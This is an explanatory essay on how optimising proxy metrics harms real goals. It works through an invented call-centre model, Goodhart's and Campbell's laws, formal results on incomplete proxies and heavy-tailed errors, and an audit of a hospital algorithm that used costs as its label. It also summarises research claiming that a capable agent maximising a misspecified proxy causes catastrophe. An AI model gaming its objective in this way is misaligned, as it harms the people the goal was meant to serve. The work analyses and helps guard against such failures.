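# Proxy metrics in deployed models: how optimising the wrong target causes harm, and what domain knowledge adds

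## What is a proxy objective, and why do deployed models have one?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers have a machine-learning model predict or maximise because they cannot directly measure what they want. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, gives everyday examples: companies use clicks to measure what people like, school authorities use pupils' test scores to identify effective teachers, and people studying crime tend to use arrests. A model is deployed once an organisation uses its outputs on real people, and from then on a gap between the proxy and what the designers want can cause harm.

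A goal is an outcome that a model's designers, or the people it affects, want, such as good health or a working internet connection. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly defines a proxy goal as one that is easier to measure than the intended goal and seems likely to correlate with it. Proxy failure occurs when optimising the proxy makes the intended outcome worse, which happens only under certain mathematical conditions.

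### An invented call centre

Imagine a broadband company that wants customers who ring about a failed connection to hang up with the problem solved, at a cost the company can bear. Its telephone system can't record whether a router works again, but it does record how long each call lasted, and call-centre managers commonly watch the average. *Due Process on Hold*, a 2026 paper on a call centre for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, lists the fields in one such data set. They include average handle time (the time an agent spends on an answered call, including the wrap-up work afterwards), waiting times, abandoned calls and calls per staff member, but none records whether callers got what they rang for.

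The company now builds a model to guide its agents. Engineers take two years of past calls and train the model to predict how many seconds a call has left after each step the agent might take next: asking another question, testing the line, transferring the caller, or closing the call. The number of seconds left is the target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome that designers train a model to predict. The training objective is to minimise prediction error. Separate software then shows the agent the step with the lowest prediction. The system as a whole therefore favours short calls, though perhaps nobody at the company would describe its purpose that way.

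In testing, the predictions turn out to be very accurate. However, Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that designers usually test a model on data whose labels came from the same process as the training labels. If the label records the outcome poorly, a good test result shows only that the model predicts the label well.

Once the software is in use, it recommends a lot of transfers and early closings because both end calls quickly. Average handle time falls, and customers start ringing back. As a made-up example, suppose 600 customers an hour develop a problem and each rings until it is solved. Before the software, calls lasted five minutes and 90 per cent of them solved the problem, so each problem took about 1.1 calls and 5.6 minutes of an agent's time. With the software, calls last four minutes and 65 per cent of them solve the problem, so each problem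 takes about 1.5 calls and 6.2 minutes. Handle time has improved by 20 per cent, but the company needs about 62 agents at work instead of 56. If discouraged customers give up instead of ringing back, costs do fall, but nobody can tell from the call records which customers gave up and which have working broadband.

Handle time in call centres also depends heavily on who is calling. Brown et al. (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, studied calls to a bank. Calls in November and December averaged 201 seconds, but calls from potential customers averaged 115 seconds and calls for help with internet services averaged 401. An agent with long calls may just get more of the internet questions. The mix of callers also changed during the day, and more of them needed long service at busy times.

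### What an action changes

The broadband company's software has another weakness that a perfect label would not fix. Suppose that in the old records, calls in which the agent booked an engineer's visit were long and often led to further calls, because agents booked visits for the worst faults. Software that ranks steps by what followed them in the past will steer agents away from booking visits, even though a visit may be the only thing that fixes a bad fault. The company needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference an action makes to an outcome compared with not taking it. The records contain what happened to callers who got a visit, but not what would have happened to the same callers without one.

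The psychologist Donald Campbell worked on the same difficulty in public programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he observed that people often cannot tell whether a project had any impact, because much would have changed anyway and many other projects might have affected the same indicators.

Some organisations do aim at the effect of an action. Passi and Barocas describe financial-aid leveraging, in which American universities predict how strongly each applicant will respond to a discount. A $20,000 scholarship might pay one needy student's full tuition. Split into four $5,000 discounts, it might attract four wealthier students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and whose remaining fees would bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. An applicant's response to a discount is the right thing to predict if the goal is revenue. But equally qualified, poorer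 applicants lose support as a result, so a correct estimate of the effect doesn't show that the university chose a good goal.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of how the data in a particular field arise, what effects actions have, what else matters and how people respond. A supervisor with ten years on the phones would know why engineers' visits look so bad in the records, and would probably guess that customers ring back when an agent cuts them off. Campbell thought evaluators should systematically collect this sort of judgement from staff, clients and their families. Where it contradicted the figures, he wanted evaluators to treat the figures as suspect until they understood the discrepancy. He compared this to physics laboratories, where meters often malfunction and people usually notice because they have a qualitative sense of what the meter should read. He thought either the judgement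 or the figures could be wrong.

### Covering part of the goal, or merely correlating with it

Some proxies are part of the goal. The broadband company has good reason to want short calls, other things being equal, because agents' time costs money and a short call frees the line for the next person. Optimising such a proxy brings a real benefit, and the damage comes through unmentioned features, which matter to the goal but do not appear in the proxy (here, whether the connection works). Campbell reports a close parallel from a government employment office, where handling cases and placing people in jobs were both real parts of the work. When managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. When managers counted the people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed the service.

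Other proxies are correlated with the goal but don't affect it. Suppose the company had chosen call length because customers gave better ratings after short calls. Easy problems lead to both short calls and satisfied customers. Cutting a difficult call short doesn't make the problem any easier, so the company might not improve satisfaction at all.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, describes the general problem using M for the measurable proxy and V for the evaluation that matters. Even if M and V correlate positively in some reference setting, the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V. The correlation describes outcomes that people have observed, whereas the expectations concern what each policy would bring about. The paper adds that this does not make every proxy harmful, and that more optimisation does not always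 make things worse. Much depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

### Why designers cannot do without proxies

Companies often can't observe the goal directly. A call centre, for example, can't see whether the broadband in a customer's home works again. *Telephone Call Centers* (2003), a review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes the data that call centres had at the time. The telephone equipment automatically logged when each call arrived, when an agent answered it and when it ended, so every call centre had data on call length. Records of the customer's dealings with the business were in a separate corporate system, and customers' opinions had to come from surveys. Software could already join the telephone and business records, but companies mostly used it to bring up the caller's details on the agent's screen.

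Some goals can't be measured in time to guide a decision. The company may want to know whether a customer will still be with it in three years, but it has to decide this month whether to keep the software. Thomas argues that metrics overemphasise short-term concerns because click-through rates and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than trust or reputation.

Cost is another reason to use a proxy. Staff could ring a sample of customers a week later and ask whether the fault had come back. That would be enough for a check, but a model may need a label for each of several million calls. Software that transcribes and grades calls would be cheaper, but its grades would be another proxy.

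Sometimes people also disagree about what the goal is. Passi and Barocas take the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" employees for a sales team. The employer may want personable people, but that quality is hard to define, let alone measure. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the task becomes predicting applicants' sales. Choosing that target settles what "good" means, though managers, colleagues and customers might well have had different views.

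### What proxies are good for

Average call length helps call centres decide how many agents to schedule. Brown et al. define the load on a call centre as the arrival rate of calls multiplied by their average length. In the simplest queueing model, if a centre has fewer agents than its load, the queue keeps growing. Average call length is useful for this planning even if nobody tries to shorten calls.

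The same study includes a proxy that held up when the researchers checked it. They wanted to measure callers' patience, which they defined as the average time people are willing to wait divided by the average time they need to wait. Neither quantity is directly observable, and estimating them takes call-by-call data and fairly involved statistics. Under simplifying assumptions, the ratio equals the number of calls served divided by the number abandoned, which any manager can look up. Across 68 quarter-hours of the day, this simpler ratio accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the harder one. The two were not numerically equal, and the assumptions did not really hold for the bank's data, so the researchers were surprised at how well the simpler ratio worked.

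Thomas is mostly critical of metrics, but she also thinks they help people test hypotheses and get past gut instinct. She recommends looking at several metrics at once, without reducing them to a single score, and listening to the people affected.

### Goodhart and Campbell

The worry about measures that become targets is older than machine learning, and its best-known version comes from monetary policy. Goodhart (1997) describes it in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career as an economist. After he joined the Bank of England in 1968, the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. His results suggested a stable relationship, which the Bank used as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that it could control money through interest rates instead. It introduced the new policy in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes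 interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it.

Goodhart noticed that something similar was happening in most developed countries, and that the relationship nearly always broke down worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. Critics blame the British episode on lax monetary policy, while Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about genuine regularities, which depend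 on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and not about spurious correlations. Goodhart's law now usually means the broader observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target.

Campbell had presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. His law is that the more heavily people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is a Soviet nail factory, which would make only its largest nails when planners set targets by weight and its smallest when they counted items. Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal. He also knew of indicators that seemed fairly resistant to corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index.

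Goodhart and Campbell were writing about people and institutions with something to gain, but a model can cause the same problem without a motive. In the invented call centre, the software recommended early closings because they had the lowest predicted times, although nobody had set out to cheat.

### Mistaken beliefs about a proxy

A usable proxy becomes a harmful one when its designers believe something false about it, typically one of the following:

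- The label records the thing it is named after, rather than whatever somebody happened to observe, report or bill for.
- The data are a neutral picture of the world, unaffected by earlier decisions about whom to examine and how to treat them.
- The people with the worst predicted outcomes are the people whom an action will help most.
- A quick improvement in the measure will lead to the later result that everyone is hoping for.
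- Anything that the metric leaves out will stay roughly as it was while the model pushes the metric up.

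## When does optimising a proxy make the real goal worse?

Optimising a metric can harm whatever the metric leaves out when both draw on the same resources. In the invented call centre, agents' time was scarce, and the software shortened calls by having agents spend less time fixing connections. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off mathematically and shows when optimising the proxy must make the real goal worse. Other researchers have studied errors in the proxy itself, which can mislead people even when nothing competes for resources.

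### A budget shared by everything that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of numerical features. The goal increases with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them and increases with each of those. Raising any feature uses more of a limited resource, and only states that stay within the limit are possible. Each feature also has a minimum value.

An optimiser then changes the world from its starting state until the proxy is as high as the budget allows. The model includes almost no assumptions about how the optimiser does this, so the results hold for any algorithm. In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about four things, including advertising revenue and the community's well-being, but put only two of them into the proxy. Whichever two they choose, the total across all four eventually drops below its starting level.

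The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose the optimiser has reached the highest possible proxy score while an omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy score, because the proxy doesn't depend on it. Using the freed budget to increase a feature the proxy includes would then raise the score, so the earlier score couldn't have been the highest possible.

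The proof holds even if the proxy omits only one feature out of a hundred, but it relies on the shared budget. If the omitted feature takes no resources to maintain, lowering it frees none for the other features and so would not improve the proxy.

A feature at its floor isn't always a bad result either. Neth (2026) gives a case in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, x and y, where the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. The optimiser puts the whole budget into y, which leaves x at zero and gives a goal score of 10. This is the best possible score, because each unit of budget adds twice as much to the goal through y as through x.

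### The compactness theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem describes when full optimisation must do damage. Ignoring the floors for now, it uses the set of all states that are within the resource limit and score at least u, where u is any chosen level of the goal. This set is compact if it includes its own boundary and is bounded, which means that a big enough change in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worse than u.

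By the theorem, these sets are compact for every u if and only if the following condition holds: for any level u, any incomplete proxy of the kind described and any unmentioned feature, full optimisation eventually brings the goal down to u or lower, provided that the feature's floor is low enough. The condition means that, however bad an outcome somebody names, optimising the proxy will lead to one at least as bad if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

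Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness. The main one is that as a feature increases, each further increase adds less value relative to the extra resources it takes. That seems realistic for many services. An agent may save the first minute on a call by cutting small talk, but will probably save the fifth by not testing the line.

### A worked example

Neth works through an example in which the goal is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature doubles how much of the budget that feature uses. Neither feature can go below zero.

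The goal score is highest when the budget is split equally between the two features. Each feature then costs 10, and since 2 to the power 3.32 is about 10, both features equal about 3.32 and the goal score is about 6.64. Now suppose beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is x alone. The optimiser lowers y to zero, where it still costs 1, and spends the other 19 on x. Both x and the goal score are then about 4.25.

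This is a clear loss from the starting point of (3, 3), where the goal score is 6. The table shows one route the optimiser could take, using the spare budget first and then taking from y.

| State | Proxy (x) | Goal (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 (start) | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| x = 3.58, y = 3 (no spare budget left) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| x = 4, y = 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| x = 4.17, y = 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
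| x = 4.25, y = 0 (end) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, while the goal improves at first and then gets worse. Increasing x from 4 to 4.25 lowers y by two units.

If the optimiser starts at (2, 2), where the goal score is 4, the same final state is a small gain. But the optimiser could first move to (4, 2), which scores 6, using only spare budget. Anyone who compared only the start with the end would record a success and miss that the goal score had been much higher along the way.

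### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth thinks the compactness theorem is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It's too weak because it shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low enough. In his example, which satisfies compactness, someone starting at (2, 2) ends up better off because y can't go below zero. If y could fall to −1, optimising the proxy would lead to a score of about 3.29, below the starting score of 4. With a floor of −10, the score would be about −5.7. How low the floor is depends on the field. For a call centre, a legal minimum standard of service might act as a floor.

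The theorem's compactness assumption is too strong because it rules out any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. If the goal never scores below some level, then for any u beneath that level, every state within the budget scores at least u. Lowering features indefinitely never exceeds the budget, so the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1. The order of the states doesn't change and the optimiser makes the same bad choice, but the theorem no longer applies. The theorem is about when outcomes can become arbitrarily bad, but most people who deploy a model need to know whether it will leave things worse than they are now.

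Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every possible state where the goal is at its highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. By the first theorem, fully optimising the proxy puts every unmentioned feature at its minimum, so under Minimal Balance it can't reach the best outcome.

Actual Balance holds if, in the starting state, some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than doing nothing. In the worked example, the best score with y at zero is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which scores 6, but fails at (2, 2), which scores 4.

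Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is usually at least somewhat well-rounded. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain from publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance. This seems right for a department that is doing reasonably well, but it's less convincing for a service that is already failing at most of what it should do, which could be nearer to (2, 2). So whether a crude proxy does harm depends partly on how good existing practice is.

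Neither condition needs an exact scale for the goal. Minimal Balance only requires people to agree on which states are best, and Actual Balance only requires them to agree on which states are better than others.

Neth also defines two measures of loss, which do need a scale:

- Ideal proxy loss is the goal's highest possible score minus its score in the state that the proxy selects. In the example this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40 before rounding.
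- Actual proxy loss is the goal's score in the starting state minus its score in the state that the proxy selects. This is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the minus sign means a gain.

The ideal loss helps an organisation decide whether to pay for better measurement. The proxy loses about 2.40 here, so finding out and maximising the true goal would be worthwhile if it cost 2 on the same scale, but not if it cost 3.

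These results all concern full optimisation, which a weaker optimiser may never reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that unless designers can supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the resulting proxy will cause a catastrophe. It also proves that however little information they supply, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this second result Goldilocks' law.

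### Four mechanisms

In the resource model, losses come from whatever the optimiser gave up. Scott Garrabrant proposed a broader classification in an online post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using basketball as the running example. He named four mechanisms by which proxies break down: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later defined them more formally and added several subtypes in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

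The regressional mechanism comes from noise. Selecting for a very high score also selects for whatever raised the score besides the real goal. Height helps in basketball, for example, but a random seven-foot person probably isn't as good as the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as only 6 feet 3 inches.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a company tries out many call scripts, and each script's score M is its true quality G plus noise N. Let G and N be independent normal variables, both with mean zero and the same variance. Now look only at scripts with a score of m. G and N have the same distribution and contribute to the total in the same way, so their expected values given m must be equal. They also have to add up to m, so each must be half of it:

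E[G | M = m] = E[N | M = m] = m/2

If the goal G and the noise N have equal variance, a script that scores 10 points above average in the trial should turn out to be about 5 points better than average. In general, the share of those 10 points that reflects the goal is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)). If the goal has three times the variance of the noise, that share is three quarters, and the script should be about 7.5 points better than average.

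Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when people keep everything that scores above a very high cut-off on the proxy. For independent normal variables, they find that the expected goal stays a constant share of the cut-off, so it keeps rising as the cut-off rises, even though the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group shrinks towards zero. They call this case benign. Garrabrant similarly points out that, if noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, although it will probably turn out worse than its score suggests.

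With the extremal mechanism, very high scores come from unusual circumstances in which the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal doesn't hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, reached that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball despite his height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the designers fitted too simple a formula to ordinary data, and the terms they left out matter only at the extremes. In the other, the formula was right for ordinary conditions but the process itself changes, as when wind speed is related to height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

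Garrabrant also describes a version that closely resembles the resource model. The proxy and the goal are correlated among naturally occurring cases, but a circular boundary limits which cases are possible. If only a few cases are sampled, the one with the highest proxy tends to have a high goal value too. With enough samples, the boundary determines the result instead of the correlation, and the chosen case lies at the point on the circle's edge where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average.

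The causal mechanism involves acting on a proxy that doesn't cause the goal. For example, someone might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball in order to grow. Acting on a proxy can also change its relationship to the goal. Someone might use a good model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind. Similarly, a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills may raise their marks on two tests and weaken the correlation between the two sets of marks.

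Garrabrant and Manheim disagree about how serious this is for AI. Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example and thought causal errors were easy to avoid where they might arise. Manheim replied in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that working out causes is difficult even with randomised trials. He gave the example of a policymaker who removes crop-eating birds without realising that the birds also eat other pests. He expected such errors to appear once systems are fully deployed, since people choose the test environments and permitted actions with the relevant causes already in mind. The call-centre software that avoided engineers' visits offers his view some support, since the problem arose without advanced AI, when somebody used a prediction to choose actions.

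In the adversarial mechanism, other people respond to the proxy for their own reasons. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant regard Campbell's law as closest to this type. They also include the story of colonial officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which supposedly led people to breed cobras to collect it.

Several mechanisms often operate together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional case doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, because noise alone makes a proxy less impressive than it looks without making it harmful.

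### When large errors are common

Noise can do more damage if its distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed how much the tail matters in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treated the proxy as the goal plus an independent error and calculated what happens as people select a smaller and smaller top fraction of candidates.

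With normal errors and a normally distributed goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero extremely slowly. But if the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, the expected goal rises at first and then drops sharply as selection gets stronger. Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only as a fixed power of x. With extreme selection, the expected goal returns to the average for randomly chosen candidates.

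A made-up example shows why. Suppose half of all call scripts solve the caller's problem and have a goal score of 1, while the other half don't and have a goal score of 0. Each script's proxy score is its goal score plus an error. The error is at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds a larger number x is (0.1/x)^2.5.

| Lowest score the company accepts | Scripts that pass | Share of passing scripts that work |
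|---|---|---|
| No minimum | All | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 1 in 540 | 85% |
| 5 | 1 in 13,000 | 64% |
| 50 | 1 in 5.4 million | 51% |

At a cut-off of 1, every working script passes and hardly any of the others do. At a cut-off of 50, a working script needs an error above 49 to pass, and a useless one needs an error above 50. Under this power law, those errors are almost equally likely, so passing is very weak evidence that a script works. With normal errors of the same spread, an error above 50 would be far less likely than one above 49, and nearly every script that passed would work.

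This problem starts when the error's tail is heavier than the goal's. Heavy tails alone aren't enough, because the argument that gave m/2 assumed only that the goal and the error had the same distribution, so it also works for two identical heavy-tailed distributions whose averages exist. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the very best candidates.

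They also give a rule of thumb for how selective people can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, choosing fewer than roughly the top 49 per cent may already be counterproductive, and with a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent. These figures are for bad cases, in which the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't. For normally distributed errors, their formula puts the limit at about one candidate in 50 billion with a correlation of 0.99. In another of their calculations, where both the goal and the error followed power laws, selection became harmful only at around one in four million. People can therefore tell little from a high correlation about how far selection can go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that people need to validate a proxy under the same selection and interventions it will guide.

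In these results, excessive selection is harmful only in the sense that it loses the benefit of the proxy. The company would have done better with a lower cut-off, but no better by choosing scripts at random. As long as the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate needs a smaller error to pass the cut-off, so it's at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The selected group therefore can't be worse on average than a random group.

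Optimising a proxy can make the real goal worse when the proxy's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected goal score falls without limit as selection increases. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors tend to occur with low goal scores, and selection pushes the goal score towards its minimum.

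A proxy's errors can depend on the goal when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually came to prefer whatever they had already seen. They chose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that gave users' own tastes ten times too much weight relative to this habit. Across all versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The highest true score of any version was 56,539. They call this result suggestive and don't claim it is compelling evidence about real systems.

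Maier, Maier and David (2025) take the argument furthest in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They point out that designers who can't write down the goal also can't measure how the proxy's errors are distributed, so they can't know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. For general-purpose AI systems, they argue, the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. They therefore treat harm from further optimisation as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation.

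The point about ignorance is sound, but it doesn't show that heavy-tailed errors are the usual case. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. The amount of selection also matters. A manager who picks the best of ten scripts will rarely encounter a one-in-a-million error, but a training process that searches an enormous number of possible behaviours might well encounter one.

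### What the theory leaves out

Most of these theorems describe the long run, but people who deploy a model usually have to judge it after weeks or months. Neth notes that we can't tell how quickly the features left out of the proxy will fall without further assumptions about the optimiser. For the short run, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in the proxy also improve the goal if two conditions hold. First, the proxy consists of the features that currently add most to the goal for the resources they use, weighted as they are in the goal. Second, the optimiser reduces other features only to free resources for these. Without the second condition, an optimiser could destroy a great deal of value for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the goal might fall straight away.

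The resource model also leaves out uncertainty, because it assumes that the optimiser knows exactly what each change will do and that nothing else is happening in the world. Neth suggests replacing each feature's value with its expected value, but this is only a partial repair because it misses cases where it matters whether bad things happen together. If two hospitals each have a 10 per cent chance of running out of beds, the expected number of beds is the same whether or not they would run out on the same night, but patients would be much worse off if they did. In practice, people also have to work out why the goal is getting worse. Neth notes that a natural disaster or the actions of opponents could lower it while the proxy was doing some good, which makes it harder to apply remedies such as stopping early or changing the proxy.

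Strategic behaviour is the largest gap for a deployed model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model keeps the budget and the meaning of each feature fixed, but people who know about a metric may change both. For instance, callers might learn that threatening to cancel gets them a more experienced agent, and then a threat to cancel no longer means what it did in the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant sketch equations for a few such situations but don't derive how large the damage would be. Majka and El-Mhamdi restrict their results to settings without adversaries and leave adversarial settings to future work.

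## What happens when the label measures something other than the need?

When a label measures something other than what people need, a model can predict it accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. The best-known example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its label was the cost of each patient's treatment, and at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Similar problems arise when designers use diagnoses as a proxy for disease, arrests for crime, or mistakes in benefit claims for fraud.

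### The hospital audit

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated health problems help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

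*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used tools. Outsiders rarely see how a company built a commercial model, but these researchers had its inputs, label and scores, along with the patients' later health records. The data came from a large academic hospital, covered 2013 to 2015, and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

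The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions to compare how ill patients with equal scores were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Based on earlier medical research, the gaps in blood pressure and in the main diabetes marker correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6 and 30 per cent respectively.

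The researchers then simulated a programme without this disparity. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure is a benchmark, not a forecast, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, information that no model would have in advance.

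### How an accurate prediction selects the wrong people

Care for Black patients in the sample cost more on average than care for White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but Black patients were much sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, a lack of time for appointments because of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care on offer.

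To see how a spending gap affects selection, suppose the health system spends $1,000 a year per unit of illness on patients in group A and $700 on patients in group B. A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, and the model predicts costs perfectly.

| Patient | Units of illness | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7 | $7,000 | $7,000 | Yes |
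| Group B | 9 | $6,300 | $6,300 | No |
| Group B | 10 | $7,000 | $7,000 | Yes |

Patients in group A qualify with 7 units of illness, while patients in group B need 10. Comparing the model's predicted costs with actual costs will show no errors, because that test does not measure illness.

A cruder model might use a cost of $1,000 per unit for everyone. It would predict $9,000 for the group B patient with 9 units, $2,700 too high, so it would do worse in testing. But it would admit both groups at 7 units. Training it to predict costs more accurately would bring the disparity back.

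The real model passed the same kind of test. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. A hospital that checked the model's cost predictions for racial bias would have found very little.

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) define a label as biased if even the best possible prediction of it corresponds to different average levels of the real outcome in different groups. In the invented example, a prediction of $7,000 corresponds to 7 units of illness in group A and 10 in group B. They also warn that fitting a separate model to each group to make predictions fairer can introduce unfairness if the label is biased. In the example, separate models would learn the difference between $1,000 and $700 per unit of illness.

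### Measurement error and prediction error

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides building a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, designers choose or construct a recorded quantity to represent the outcome they care about. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that quantity. Every predictive model involves both steps, but designers often take the measurement step without noticing, by using whatever label is in the data.

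Each step can introduce its own error. Let Y* be the real outcome, Y the label and Ŷ the model's prediction. Then

Ŷ − Y* = (Ŷ − Y) + (Y − Y*)

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the measurement error. If the designers treat every $1,000 of cost as one unit of illness, then for the group B patient with 9 units of illness, Y* is 9, while Y and Ŷ are both 6.3. The prediction error is zero and the measurement error is −2.7.

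As with the call-centre software, ordinary testing can measure only the prediction error, because nobody recorded Y*. Guerdan and colleagues therefore want designers to assess the label's construct validity, or how well it measures the intended concept. This takes other evidence, such as whether the model also predicts related outcomes that experts consider reasonable.

Researchers have often skipped this step. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human judgement with a model's predictions, all of which assume the label and the real outcome are the same. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) makes a similar complaint about current practice and proposes a statistical test for whether a model predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, as well as it predicts the intended outcome.

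### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing a different label. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

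| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, to 26.7 per cent. The model trained on chronic conditions captured less of total spending than the model trained on costs, but almost as much of avoidable spending. The Black share was still far below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, presumably in part because the model had to predict illnesses that were already known in the simulation.

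Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have produced 26.9 per cent.

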